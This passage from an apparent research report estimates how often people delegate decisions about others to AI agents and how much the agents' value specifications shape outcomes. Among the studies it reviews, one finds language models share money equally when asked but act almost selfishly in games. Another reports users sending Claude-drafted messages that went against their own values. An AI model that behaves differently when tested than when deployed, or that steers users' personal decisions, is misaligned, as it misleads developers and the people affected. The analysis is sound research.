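Disclosure could even encourage delegation by people who want to avoid blame. Feier and colleagues' participants were more lenient after a wrong answer if the decider had left the puzzle to an algorithm, but they had to know about the delegation to take it into account. A manager who wants to tell a disappointed colleague that the AI chose the split has no reason to hide that it was used. The three-point drop that Dvorak and colleagues measured could therefore be a net figure, with disclosure deterring some players from delegating and encouraging others to do so.

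## Projecting delegation rates

Experiments have put the share of people or decisions going to a machine anywhere from 4% to 86%:

| Study | Who chose | Alternative to the machine | Stakes | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hüholt and Szech | Principals | Deciding themselves | A real donation of $5 or $7 | 17–30% |
| *Choose Your Agent* | Principals | Trading themselves | Bonuses averaging $4.50 | 34% of decisions |
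| Tontrup and Sprigman | Principals | Dividing the money without ChatGPT | $10 | About 35% |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Principals | Playing themselves | Small real payoffs | 38% of decisions |
| Köbis and colleagues | Principals | Reporting die rolls themselves | Up to 25 cents from cheating | 50–53% |
| Feier and colleagues | Principals | Their own puzzle answers | Another participant's pay | 56% |
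| Normann and colleagues | Principals | Setting prices themselves | Profits in a market game | 45–86% |
| Chugunova and Luhan | Affected persons | Another participant | Their own earnings | 64% |
| Slider experiment | Affected persons | A human who could change the rule | Their own earnings | 18% |
| Bigman and Gray | Onlookers | A doctor, with or without a computer's advice | None (hypothetical) | 4% |

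The table can't show whether delegation is rising or falling, because no two rows use the same design in different years. The rates for principals drop from 56% in 2022 to between 17% and 38% in the 2026 studies, but the 56% comes from people who could leave a logic puzzle to an algorithm, and the lowest rates come from people choosing between two charities.

The same design gives different rates in different samples, as the range for Hüholt and Szech shows. An annual survey that asked the same question each time would therefore need large, closely matched samples to detect a change of a few percentage points.

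### What people leave to a chatbot

Records of actual use capture choices that no experimenter set up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Two of its measures come close to delegation. *Value judgment distortion potential* means that a user leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether a partner's behavior is acceptable. *Action distortion potential* means that a user largely leaves a value-laden decision or action to the AI, such as what to write to that partner.

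A summary by Anthropic gives the odds of each level of severity. Per 100,000 conversations, they come to roughly:

| | Value judgments | Value-laden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,400 (occasionally asks for the AI's opinion) | 2,100 (seeks direction on minor decisions) |
| Moderate | 480 (regularly asks it what is right or wrong) | 880 (regularly hands over significant single decisions) |
| Severe | 48 (systematically leaves moral judgment to it) | 17 (hands over many decisions in many areas of life) |

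Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, rated the conversations after a smaller model filtered out those where the question hardly arises, such as coding help. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation mild would fail only on the severe ones. The line between mild and moderate is therefore uncertain, which matters here because users in mild cases only take advice and keep the final say.

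Excluding mild cases, about 0.5% of conversations involved handing over value judgments and 0.9% involved handing over value-laden actions. These are shares of all conversations, about 40% of which concerned software development, so they are not delegation rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, including false beliefs, compared with less than 1% of those about software. (The chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5% for relationships.) The 8% also leaves out everyone who decided without asking Claude. If people face 1,000 difficult relationship decisions, discuss 100 of them with Claude and hand over 8 of those, they hand over a decision in 8% of conversations but hand over only 0.8% of all their decisions.

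Many of these users didn't strictly delegate anything. In the most common pattern of handing over an action, Claude wrote a complete script, often for a message to a partner or relative, and the user appeared to send it unchanged. The user could still have edited it, so Claude had only given advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define delegation differently in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, as adopting an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking or thought, which would include sending the script. They point to growing use of AI for health, legal, financial and emotional guidance, but most of the studies they cite measure willingness or reported use. They conclude that the evidence can't yet show how widespread delegation is.

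Sharma and colleagues also come closest to measuring change over time. They applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the topics where such conversations were most common, so a shift toward those topics can't fully explain the increase.

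A change in who gives feedback might explain the rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 involve handing over a personal decision and 400 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model halves the complaints, users rate only 800 conversations, and the share that involve handing over a decision rises from 5% to 6.25% although nobody has changed how they decide. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't attribute the rise to any single cause. One year of voluntary feedback is too little to extrapolate from.

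People also differ a great deal in how readily they use an agent. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 routine tasks in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. Fifty of the students could do each task themselves or ask a built-in AI assistant, and the rest had no assistant. Among the 50, differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how often they messaged the assistant. The researchers told half of the 50 to rely on the assistant as much as possible, but this raised average use only modestly.

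Students didn't use the assistant significantly less for risky operations such as deleting records. This is weak evidence about value-laden decisions, since deleting a record in a test system harms nobody. The variation between students is more useful for forecasting. If managers also vary, an average rate of 30% could mean that a minority delegate nearly everything. An improvement that appeals to that minority would hardly raise the rate, because they already delegate.

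### What could raise or lower the rate

Studies fairly consistently find that people delegate difficult decisions more often, whether to an AI (Hüholt and Szech) or to another person (Steffel and Williams). But there is no particular reason to expect decisions about other people to become steadily harder, so difficulty is more useful for predicting which decisions people will hand over than whether the overall rate will rise.

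Cheaper and more convenient agents should raise delegation, but the evidence on value-laden decisions is thin. In Dizon and colleagues' study, students clicked 5.7 times on average when told to rely on the assistant and 10 times when they had none, but they took about as long. Effort can't be the only consideration, because about a third of Tontrup and Sprigman's participants involved ChatGPT even though doing so made the experiment much longer.

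**Better performance.** Managers delegated more hiring decisions after feedback on their own results, so performance can matter when people can measure it, but they can't measure it for a bonus split. In the donation experiments, people who delegated to the AI thought much more highly of its moral judgment than those who didn't. If they delegated because of that opinion, rather than forming it afterward to justify their choice, growing trust in AI could raise the delegation rate considerably.

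**Defaults.** Delegation would probably rise if software split bonuses automatically unless the manager intervened, because a default takes effect when people do nothing. Dizon and colleagues argue that an interface default won't produce uniform use of an agent, since even an explicit instruction didn't. This doesn't follow, because obeying an instruction takes effort, unlike accepting a default. We can't estimate the size of the rise from the donation experiments, because participants had to press a button to delegate.

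**Experience** could push delegation rates either way. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) presents a theory, without data, of how people's habits change as they use AI. These habits range from working through every argument themselves to accepting the AI's output by default. People move toward acceptance when they trust the AI or find checking tiresome, and move back when they notice errors. By this logic, managers should drift toward accepting an agent's bonus splits, since nobody can show that a split is an error and checking one properly takes as much thought as making it.

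But people can be unhappy that they delegated even when they find no error. Some of Claude's users regretted sending messages it had drafted because the words didn't feel like their own. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, but fewer when they showed signs of having acted against their own values. Most delegators in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' study also wanted to play for themselves next time. Whether experience makes people delegate more may depend on how often they see the consequences.

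**Disclosure and liability.** Disclosure has the clearest measured effect. It reduces delegation slightly, but this was measured only among strangers who never met again. Keeping the principal officially responsible probably lowers delegation too, but the evidence comes from Steffel and colleagues' experiments with human delegates. If an agent's provider accepted liability for the agent's decisions, people who fear blame would have more reason to use it.

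### When people copy one another

A manager may also start using an agent because a colleague did well with one. Evolutionary models represent this by having simulated people copy those who earn more.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three AI models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The agents then played repeated games in which everyone gains if enough of them cooperate. After each set of games, every user looked at one randomly chosen peer and copied that peer's choice of model and instruction with probability

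$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_{\text{peer}} - \pi_{\text{own}})}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a user's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who earned 0.5 has a 50% chance of copying a peer who earned the same and about a 55% chance of copying a peer who earned 0.7. This small advantage adds up over the simulation's 2,000 generations.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with public-spirited agents at the end | 18–56% | 9–19% |
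| Total payoff, from worst possible (0%) to best (100%) | 57–91% | 4–23% |

The ranges cover three different games. In a group of 64, a selfish agent's user earns more by benefiting from the others' cooperation, so peers copy the selfish instruction until little cooperation remains. Groups of four sometimes consist entirely of public-spirited agents by chance, and their users then do well enough for others to copy them. Every user in this model already has an agent, so the simulation describes which instructions spread among people who delegate, not whether delegation itself spreads.

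*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) compares delegating with playing directly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* explains that the model distinguishes between people and delegates by when and how errors can occur. If a person who plays directly has a 5% chance of a slip in each of ten rounds, the chance of at least one slip is about 40%. Someone who picks an agent could have only one 5% chance of a mistake, though a badly chosen agent would keep playing badly.

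In that model, choosing a ready-made agent did best in the long run, so people who copied success would eventually delegate. How readily they delegated seemed to depend on the mix of players who paid a fair share, made up for others' shortfalls or reciprocated. Real participants were more reluctant to delegate than the model implies. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests that unequal earnings may explain their reluctance and could hold back adoption. The model also leaves out any wish to stay in control, because its players copy others based only on payoffs.

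An agent can also become less popular because it works. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model a prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of people. Selfish people care only about money. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, and they cooperate if they think the other player probably will. Nobody can tell the two apart. Each person chooses between an ordinary AI, which can cooperate or defect as its user wishes, and a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate. The other player sees which AI was chosen, so they can rely on a moral one to cooperate.

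Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example: $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, $5 for the defector and $0 for the cooperator. Suppose also that conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population and that mutual cooperation is worth an extra $3 to them. Without the moral AI, everybody defects, because conditional cooperators need at least a 50% chance of meeting someone who will cooperate. With it, 70% of conditional cooperators (28% of the population) adopt the moral AI, and the rest cooperate when they meet one of its users.

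But selfish people defect against those users and earn $2.12 on average, while conditional cooperators earn $1.31. Ao and Wu assume that preferences that earn more money become more common. As conditional cooperators fall to 25% of the population, the share of people using the moral AI falls to 10%, and it reaches zero when they make up one-sixth. If people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses the ordinary AI, everyone may adopt the moral one and earn $3, though worse outcomes are also possible.

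This process depends on people's preferences changing, which Ao and Wu assume happens slowly, so it has little bearing on delegation over the next few years. It does suggest that an agent's early popularity may not last if other people learn to exploit it.

### An illustrative projection

The same kind of logistic rule can describe the choice between delegating and deciding oneself. Suppose a manager has $100 at stake in a negotiation. As before, $b$ is the benefit of delegating, $c$ the cost of the other side's reaction and $q$ the chance that they find out. Adding the value of control, $v$, gives

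$$\text{delegation rate} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b - v - qc)/s}}.$$

If the benefit equals the costs, half of managers delegate. The number $s$ determines how strongly people respond to a change in either. A few dollars change many people's minds when $s$ is small, but few when it is large, because most people then have other reasons for their choice.

Experiments provide rough values for two of these quantities. Bartling and colleagues' control premium of 16.7% suggests a $v$ of $17, although their delegates were human. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, an early version of their study of ChatGPT as a stand-in, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) calculated that average payoffs were 6% lower when players faced the AI, so $c$ can start at $6. The reduction ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

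The remaining two, $b$ and $s$, have to be fitted. With $b = 3$ and $s = 40$, the formula gives a delegation rate of 38% when the other side always finds out, since $(3 - 17 - 6)/40 = -0.5$, and 41% when they never do. These match the rates with and without disclosure in the published version of Dvorak and colleagues' study, so the starting point is a fit to one experiment and not an independent prediction.

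All three scenarios assume that disclosure is complete ($q = 1$):

- **Pushback:** agents don't improve, and people who deal with one another repeatedly punish AI use much more than strangers do.
- **Gradual change:** agents save more work and get better terms, but attitudes stay the same.
- **Rapid change:** agents become far more useful, people care less about control, and the penalty halves as delegation becomes normal.

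| | $b$ | $v$ | $c$ | Rate if people respond weakly | Central rate | Rate if people respond strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3 | $17 | $6 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Pushback | $3 | $17 | $20 | 37% | 30% | 26% |
| Gradual change | $15 | $17 | $6 | 39% | 45% | 49% |
| Rapid change | $40 | $7 | $3 | 42% | 68% | 80% |

The scenarios have no dates because the experiments don't show how quickly $b$ might grow. The $7 for control in the last row is Bartling and colleagues' premium measured by expected earnings, but the $20 penalty and the two larger benefits are guesses.

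How strongly people respond makes the most difference. In the rapid scenario it moves the rate by 38 points, from 42% to 80%. The central value of $s$ depends on disclosure having lowered delegation by about three points, with a margin of error of about 2.5. If the true effect was 5.5 points, people respond strongly and $s$ is about 26. If it was half a point, $s$ is about 280, and even a far better agent would win over few people. (The two outer columns keep the starting rate at 38% and apply the same dollar changes.)

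The benefit of delegating, $b$, has the next largest effect. Returning $b$ to $3 in the rapid scenario lowers the central rate from 68% to 46%, while restoring the original value of control lowers it only to 62% and restoring the original penalty only to 66%. A one-dollar change in any of the three has the same size of effect in the formula, so $b$ matters more only because it could plausibly change by more.

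A forecaster could estimate $s$ much better by paying people to delegate, as in Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's menu of payments. A $10 payment would raise delegation from 38% to 44% if $s$ is 40, but to 62% if $s$ is 10. The same test would work for a bonus split, even though the manager has no money of their own at stake and the $100 in this example has no obvious counterpart.

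## Working out how much the agent's value specification matters

A manager who tells an AI agent to pay each colleague $500 has delegated the payment, but the agent's values have no effect on it. They also have no effect if the manager reads the agent's proposed split and replaces it. A projected delegation rate of 38% or 68% is therefore only an upper limit on the share of decisions that the value specification settles through delegation. A simple formula, meant as an illustration and not as an established measure, multiplies three shares:

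$$\text{influence} = \text{share delegated} \times \text{share left open by instructions} \times \text{share not changed on review}$$

Each share applies only to the decisions that remain after the previous step. Out of 1,000 bonus decisions, suppose managers delegate 400, leave the choice open in 200 of those, and let the agent's choice stand in 160 of those 200. The influence is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.16.$$

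If managers later delegate 60% of decisions and leave the choice open in 70% of those, it becomes

$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.336.$$

Influence has more than doubled, although delegation rose by only half. The two shares could easily rise together, since a manager who comes to trust an agent may use it more often and explain less.

Researchers need to measure the review rate on decisions that the instructions left open. A manager can easily check whether the agent paid each person $500, but has no clear standard for checking whether it followed "split it fairly". A review rate averaged over both kinds of instruction could be far from the rate for vague ones.

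### What the principal would have done

An influence of 0.16 means that the agent's values determine 16% of the decisions, though the principal might have made the same choices. If the agent pays $500 each and the manager would have done the same, the outcome is unchanged. The effect on outcomes is the influence multiplied by the average gap between the agent's choice and the one the principal would have made.

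That gap depends on who delegates. Tontrup and Sprigman found that prosocial people were more likely to involve ChatGPT. In the earlier invented example, the 35 people who involved it would have given an average of $3.14 without its influence, compared with $2.50 for all 100 people. Suppose an agent always gives $5 for those 35. It then adds an average of $1.86 to their gifts. Using the average for all 100 people as the baseline would overstate this as $2.50. If the agent's values settle 16% of all decisions, the average gift rises by about 30 cents, whereas the wrong baseline would give 40 cents.

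The gap also depends on which cases people hand over. Hüholt and Szech's participants delegated more often when they found the choice hard. Someone who struggles to choose between two charities may be almost indifferent between them, and would hardly mind which one the agent picked. But the choice affects the children who would get a mosquito net or vitamin A just as much as if it had been easy. A gap that is small for the principal can therefore be large for the people affected.

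Averages can hide gaps too. If an agent pays the newer colleague $100 more than the manager would have in half of all cases, and $100 less in the other half, the average gap is zero even though every split is off by $100. Whether gaps cancel out over many decisions depends on how similar the gaps are.

### Departures that move together

Suppose 10,000 managers each leave a bonus split to a delegate. The amount paid to the newer colleague departs from what the manager would have chosen, sometimes up and sometimes down, with a standard deviation of $20. If the departures are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their average is

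$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.20,$$

or 20 cents. If all the delegates are agents with the same value specification, their departures tend to go in the same direction. With a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of $n$ departures, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average varies by

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, this gives

$$20 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 9{,}999 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 20 \times \sqrt{0.50005} \approx 14.1.$$

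The average is now about 70 times as variable. We can think of each departure as a part that all the agents share plus a part specific to the case. Averaging over many decisions cancels the case-specific parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. Even a correlation of 0.01 between departures makes the average vary by $2, ten times as much as when they are unrelated.

The $14 reflects uncertainty about which values the agents will turn out to have. Once the agents are in use, the same shift applies to all 10,000 splits, and it might be $14 in favor of newer colleagues or close to nothing. If the agents' values determine only 16% of the splits and the managers' own choices determine the rest, the average across all splits varies by about $2.30. Human deputies would not be perfectly independent either, because people in one company share norms about pay, so the 20 cents is too low for them,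 though it's hard to say by how much.

### How models divide money by default

The equal split is the most common default. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues had eight language models, each from a different developer, play the dictator in a dictator game, using ten neutral wordings of the task and repeating each ten times per model. Most models typically gave away half, whereas people give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-analysis the study cites. Models that departed from an equal split usually gave more than half. Versions of Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Qwen was more inclined than the others to keep it.

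This is weak evidence of what an agent would do for a user. A language model has no use for $10, so it gives up nothing by sharing, but an agent acting for a manager or a buyer gives away that person's money. Developers have also since replaced all eight models.

The study is more useful on *system prompts*, the instructions that a company places before a user's messages. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models, but long ones taken from actual chatbots sometimes made a large difference. DeepSeek's prompt made several models more generous, including DeepSeek's own, GPT and Gemini. Grok's prompt had a similar effect on GPT and Gemini, while Claude's had no significant effect on any model. (The paper lists Llama both among the models that shifted and among those that hardly did.) A company that edits its chatbot's general instructions could thus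 unintentionally change how it divides money.

Trivial details affected how much some models gave. Gemini gave away far more when the amount was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sums grew, while people become less generous. DeepSeek and Claude almost always stayed close to an equal split.

A model that shares equally when asked to divide money may still play selfishly when it has something to win. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared the two situations in three recent models: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. They assume that a model values an outcome, apart from a scaling constant, at

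$$U = m\,\big[aY + (1-a)X\big] + gE - q\,|X - Y|.$$

Here $X$ is the model's own payoff, $Y$ is its partner's and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weights $m$, $q$ and $g$ measure how much money, equality and the environment count. The altruism weight $a$ is 0 if only the model's own money counts, 0.5 if both players' money counts equally, and 1 if only the partner's does.

One of their games is a *public goods game*, in which each player can put tokens into a project that benefits both. Suppose each token returns 0.5 to the player who contributes it and 0.8 to the partner. The contributor then loses a net 0.5 per token, and the partner gains 0.8. A model that bases its choice only on the two payoffs should contribute if $0.8\,a > 0.5\,(1-a)$, which holds when the altruism weight $a$ is above about 0.38. It contributes everything it has at a weight of 0.5 and nothing at 0.

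Abels and colleagues searched for the weights that best explained each model's choices. They allowed for mistakes such as planning only one step ahead, repeating the previous action or choosing at random, so that a blunder wouldn't count as selfishness. At first, the models had no instructions about what to value. In 15 sets of one-off choices, all three weighed their own and their partner's payoffs about equally, but in the games their altruism weights were close to zero. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted.

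A developer who tests an agent by asking it to divide $10 could therefore badly misjudge how it will treat a counterpart. For the same reason, the equal splits in Einwiller and colleagues' study are limited evidence of how agents will bargain.

Abels and colleagues then described 24 sets of priorities to the models in ordinary language, much as a user might. The models followed the broad priorities, with correlations between intended and inferred weights ranging from 0.87 to 0.92 across the games. Altruism weights averaged 0.05 for models told to care only about their own payoff and 0.93 for those told to care only about their partner's.

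Instructions to balance several aims worked less well. The average weight on money in the games was 0.47 when the intended weight was one-third and 0.48 when it was one-half, so the models' behavior hardly reflected the difference. Instructions could also work in one game but not in another. Models told to value only the environment put a weight of 0.98 on it in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in a game about managing a shared resource.

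These experiments used one wording for each set of priorities, and the model knew the rule its partners followed. Models might balance aims better or worse with other wordings. Still, the results suggest that describing one's priorities doesn't settle what the agent will choose. People might naturally tell a bargaining agent, "Look after my interests, but be fair to her too," which requires the kind of balance that the models reproduced poorly.

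### How much of the principal comes through

An agent could also pass on its principal's characteristics, including some that the principal never mentions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent in negotiations over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 for it elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations before submitting them, and they earned a larger bonus the better both agents did.

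It mattered who wrote the agents' instructions. Results varied at least as much as when people haggled directly, so the agents did not impose a style of their own. Participants' measured characteristics, including demographics and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. The text of the instructions explained 63%. According to Bronevetsky's summary of a talk on *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the gender gap when agents bargained ran in the opposite direction from the gap when people bargained directly, so agents don't simply reproduce how their principals would have bargained. Replacing the AI model made little difference.

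This is good evidence that detailed instructions can outweigh the choice of model, but it is weaker evidence about values. Everyone had the same goal of getting as much money as possible, so the differences between principals reflect skill and style more than views about fairness. Imas and colleagues call part of this skill *machine fluency*, the ability to instruct an agent so that it does what one wants.

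The share of variation that instructions explain also can't reveal an effect common to all agents. Suppose three sellers' agents would gain $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 from a deal. A new value specification makes each agent concede $500 more, so they gain $500, $1,500 and $2,500. The instructions explain all of the variation both before and after the change, even though every seller gains $500 less. Replacing the model is a better test for this kind of effect, but it would miss the effect of any values the models share.

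Anthropic's Project Deal produced the reverse pattern. The choice of model significantly affected prices, but instructions to bargain aggressively did not. The agents weren't ignoring their instructions. When one employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, it kept up that style throughout its listings and negotiations.

The results most likely conflict because the agents' instructions differed in detail. Imas and colleagues asked for a "strategic playbook" covering many situations, and participants could test theirs. Project Deal's agents worked from interviews that lasted less than ten minutes. An agent told only to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" still has to decide when to give way and by how much. The models in Project Deal also differed greatly in ability. When the stronger model sold to the weaker one, the average price was $24.18, compared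 with $18.63 when the stronger model was on both sides. This difference probably reflects bargaining skill rather than values, so Project Deal doesn't directly measure the influence of a value specification either.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) supports the view that carefully written instructions matter. It analyzed more than 120,000 negotiations between AI agents that followed instructions written by competition entrants. Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant ones captured more of the value. But competition entrants have a much stronger incentive to write good instructions than a manager who just wants to get a bonus split done.

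### What developers write down

Where instructions leave a choice open, developers' published rules give some idea of what an agent should do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its aims include empowering developers and users and preventing serious harm "to users or others". Helping a user defraud a supplier would conflict with the second aim. But few people would call it serious harm to pay one colleague $300 and the other $700. In most disputes over bonuses, prices and chores, one person likewise gets less than they might have but is not seriously harmed.

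OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. People affected by the agent's decisions usually don't give it any instructions, so a ranking of instructions can't protect them by itself. Their interests have to be covered by a rule someone else has written or by the user's request.

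Under the chain of command, OpenAI also expects an agent to fill in details that its instructions leave out, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. That works well for an agent that is booking a flight and shouldn't cancel a meeting to do it. In a bonus split, the effect on colleagues is the purpose of the task, so limiting side effects doesn't help the agent choose between equality, equity and need.

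OpenAI also says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This addresses conflicts between the user and the company, but not those between the user and a third party.

The Model Spec acknowledges that OpenAI's production models don't yet fully reflect it. A forecaster therefore has to test an agent in situations that resemble its actual use, rather than infer its behavior from the published document.

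### Values learned from other people's choices

An agent that learns by example takes its values from whoever supplied the examples, and those people may have had no reason to be fair. In Klockmann and colleagues' experiment, 161 dictators trained an algorithm through their choices. When the algorithm also decided for a future pair, it gave the first dictator's 30 choices the same weight as the future dictator's own 30, so half of its evidence about what the future dictator wanted came from a stranger.

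Some of the choices set the dictator's interest directly against the receiver's. In those, dictators picked the option that was better for themselves at these rates:

| Whom the algorithm decided for | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| The dictator's own pair | 66% |
| Also a future pair | 68% |
| Also a future pair, and the dictator got a share of the future dictator's earnings | 73% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance that the share came from the future receiver's earnings | 48% |

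The first three rates don't differ significantly, although each comes from only 30 to 34 dictators. The drop from 73% to 48% is too large to attribute to chance. It also seems too large for self-protection alone to explain, because the receivers' payoffs made up only about a tenth of these dictators' expected earnings.

If a company trained a bonus agent on past decisions by managers whose own pay the agent would never set, the agent's rule could therefore reflect those managers' indifference to how it treats their subordinates. An agent trained on these dictators would also divide money much more selfishly than the language models in Einwiller and colleagues' study, so values "learned in training" can differ considerably between agents.

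Copying what people do might not satisfy the public even if the people were fair. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, presented 1,002 US adults with a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it toward one. Each participant judged one of four versions:

| Whose action participants judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
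| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers lowered approval by about 9 percentage points, even though every robot has a programmer. Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter, more rule-based standards when they can see the human decision behind a machine's behavior. The evidence is moderate. The 13-point gap between what the robot should do and what the engineers should program it to do is clear, but the 8-point gap between the repairman and the engineers narrowly missed statistical significance.

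A bonus split involves no deaths, and different standards may apply. Chen and Xie cite a study by Kneer and Viehoff in which people were more likely to want fairness put above total welfare when an AI, rather than a human, allocated scarce resources. A developer who expects public scrutiny might therefore prefer a simple rule that is easy to defend, such as equal shares. This could be one reason equal splits are so common. Einwiller and colleagues also mention that models may rely on fairness as a safe answer.

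### Influence on decisions that people keep

AI can also change decisions that people don't hand over to it. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, trained an AI on earlier dictator games to predict how much a particular dictator would give. Dictators who saw the prediction before deciding gave less than those who received none. In another version, an earlier participant acted as a "human overseer" who decided whether to pass the prediction on. Giving fell most when the overseer deliberately withheld the prediction.

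Dictators who never saw the prediction can't have been following it or defying the specific amount predicted. Gorny and colleagues were interested in *reactance*, people's tendency to push back when their freedom seems threatened. Dictators might well react this way if they know that someone has a prediction of their behavior and won't share it. Whatever the reason, recipients got less even though the dictators kept full control.

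The illustrative formula leaves such effects out. If managers delegate 40% of bonus decisions, and AI advice, drafts or predictions change one in ten of the other 60%, that adds 0.06 to the influence of 0.16. But not all of this increase would reflect the value specification. An adviser that recommends equal shares passes on its values, whereas the dictators in this experiment reacted to a forecast of their own behavior.

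### Could the influence stay small?

A skeptic could accept that people will delegate a good deal and still expect the value specification to matter little. Principals could give precise instructions, competition could drive out agents whose values don't suit their users, and people could correct whatever they dislike on review. With invented but not unreasonable numbers, instructions and review can have a large effect:

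| | Delegated | Left open | Not changed | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 40% | 50% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Precise instructions | 40% | 10% | 80% | 0.03 |
| Careful review | 40% | 50% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Precise instructions and careful review | 40% | 10% | 40% | 0.02 |
| More delegation, vaguer instructions | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.34 |

Precise instructions are the most promising of these safeguards, and Imas and colleagues' results show that they can work when people have a clear goal, time to experiment and money at stake. A manager who is unsure which split is fair doesn't have a clear goal. Once the manager has worked out that one colleague should get $620 because she worked longer hours, there is little left to delegate. People who delegate because the choice is hard, or because they don't want to be responsible for it, have the least reason to be precise. In Köbis and colleagues'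 experiments, people also readily gave vague instructions when the interface let them do so with a dial.

No set of instructions covers every case, either. *Agentic Interactions* calls the resulting danger *specification hazard*. When a human employee's contract has gaps, the employer can still influence the employee through pay and reputation. An AI agent fills gaps in its instructions according to objectives that its principal can't inspect. Personalization might fill some of these gaps with the principal's own values, but the brief questionnaire in Dvorak and colleagues' study only slightly convinced other players that ChatGPT decided as its user would have.

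Competition should weed out agents that give away their users' money, if users notice. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices without clearly noticing. An agent whose values made it concede slightly too much could also go unnoticed. The two colleagues whose bonus the agent divides can't switch to another agent, because the manager picks it.

Where competition does work, it can make agents' values more harmful to others. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of agents as a game between their users and show that its equilibria can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players would pick a defecting agent and get $1 each instead of $3. The agents' values still affect the users, and competition has selected selfish ones, as it did in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated.

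Madmon and Tennenholtz propose mediation as a remedy. For example, a mediator could offer to play for anyone who signs up. If both players sign up, it cooperates for both and each gets $3. If only one signs up, it defects for that player, so a player who leaves in order to defect gets only $1. But the mediator's rule is itself a value specification, and it applies to everyone who signs up.

Competition could also help by producing models with different values. If four models with unrelated values each handled a quarter of the 10,000 bonus splits, the shifts common to each model's splits would partly cancel, and the average would vary by about $7 instead of $14. Actual models are probably less varied than that. The eight models in Einwiller and colleagues' study came from eight developers, and most of the models chose the same equal split.

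Review has the weakest support for decisions of this kind. Players in *Choose Your Agent* left 71% of the adviser's proposals unchanged, although they could judge them by the exact value of every chip. At that rate, the influence in the starting example would fall only from 0.16 to 0.14. A manager reviewing one split can't tell whether a $14 departure comes from the agent's values or from the details of the case.

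A company can detect the shared shift by looking at many splits together. If 100 managers write down the amounts they would pay before they see the agent's, the peculiarities of individual cases largely cancel, and the average difference estimates the shift to within about $3. The company could then correct the agent once for everyone. It would also learn the gap between the agent's choices and the principals', provided that the 100 managers would normally have delegated and the cases are ones they would have handed over.

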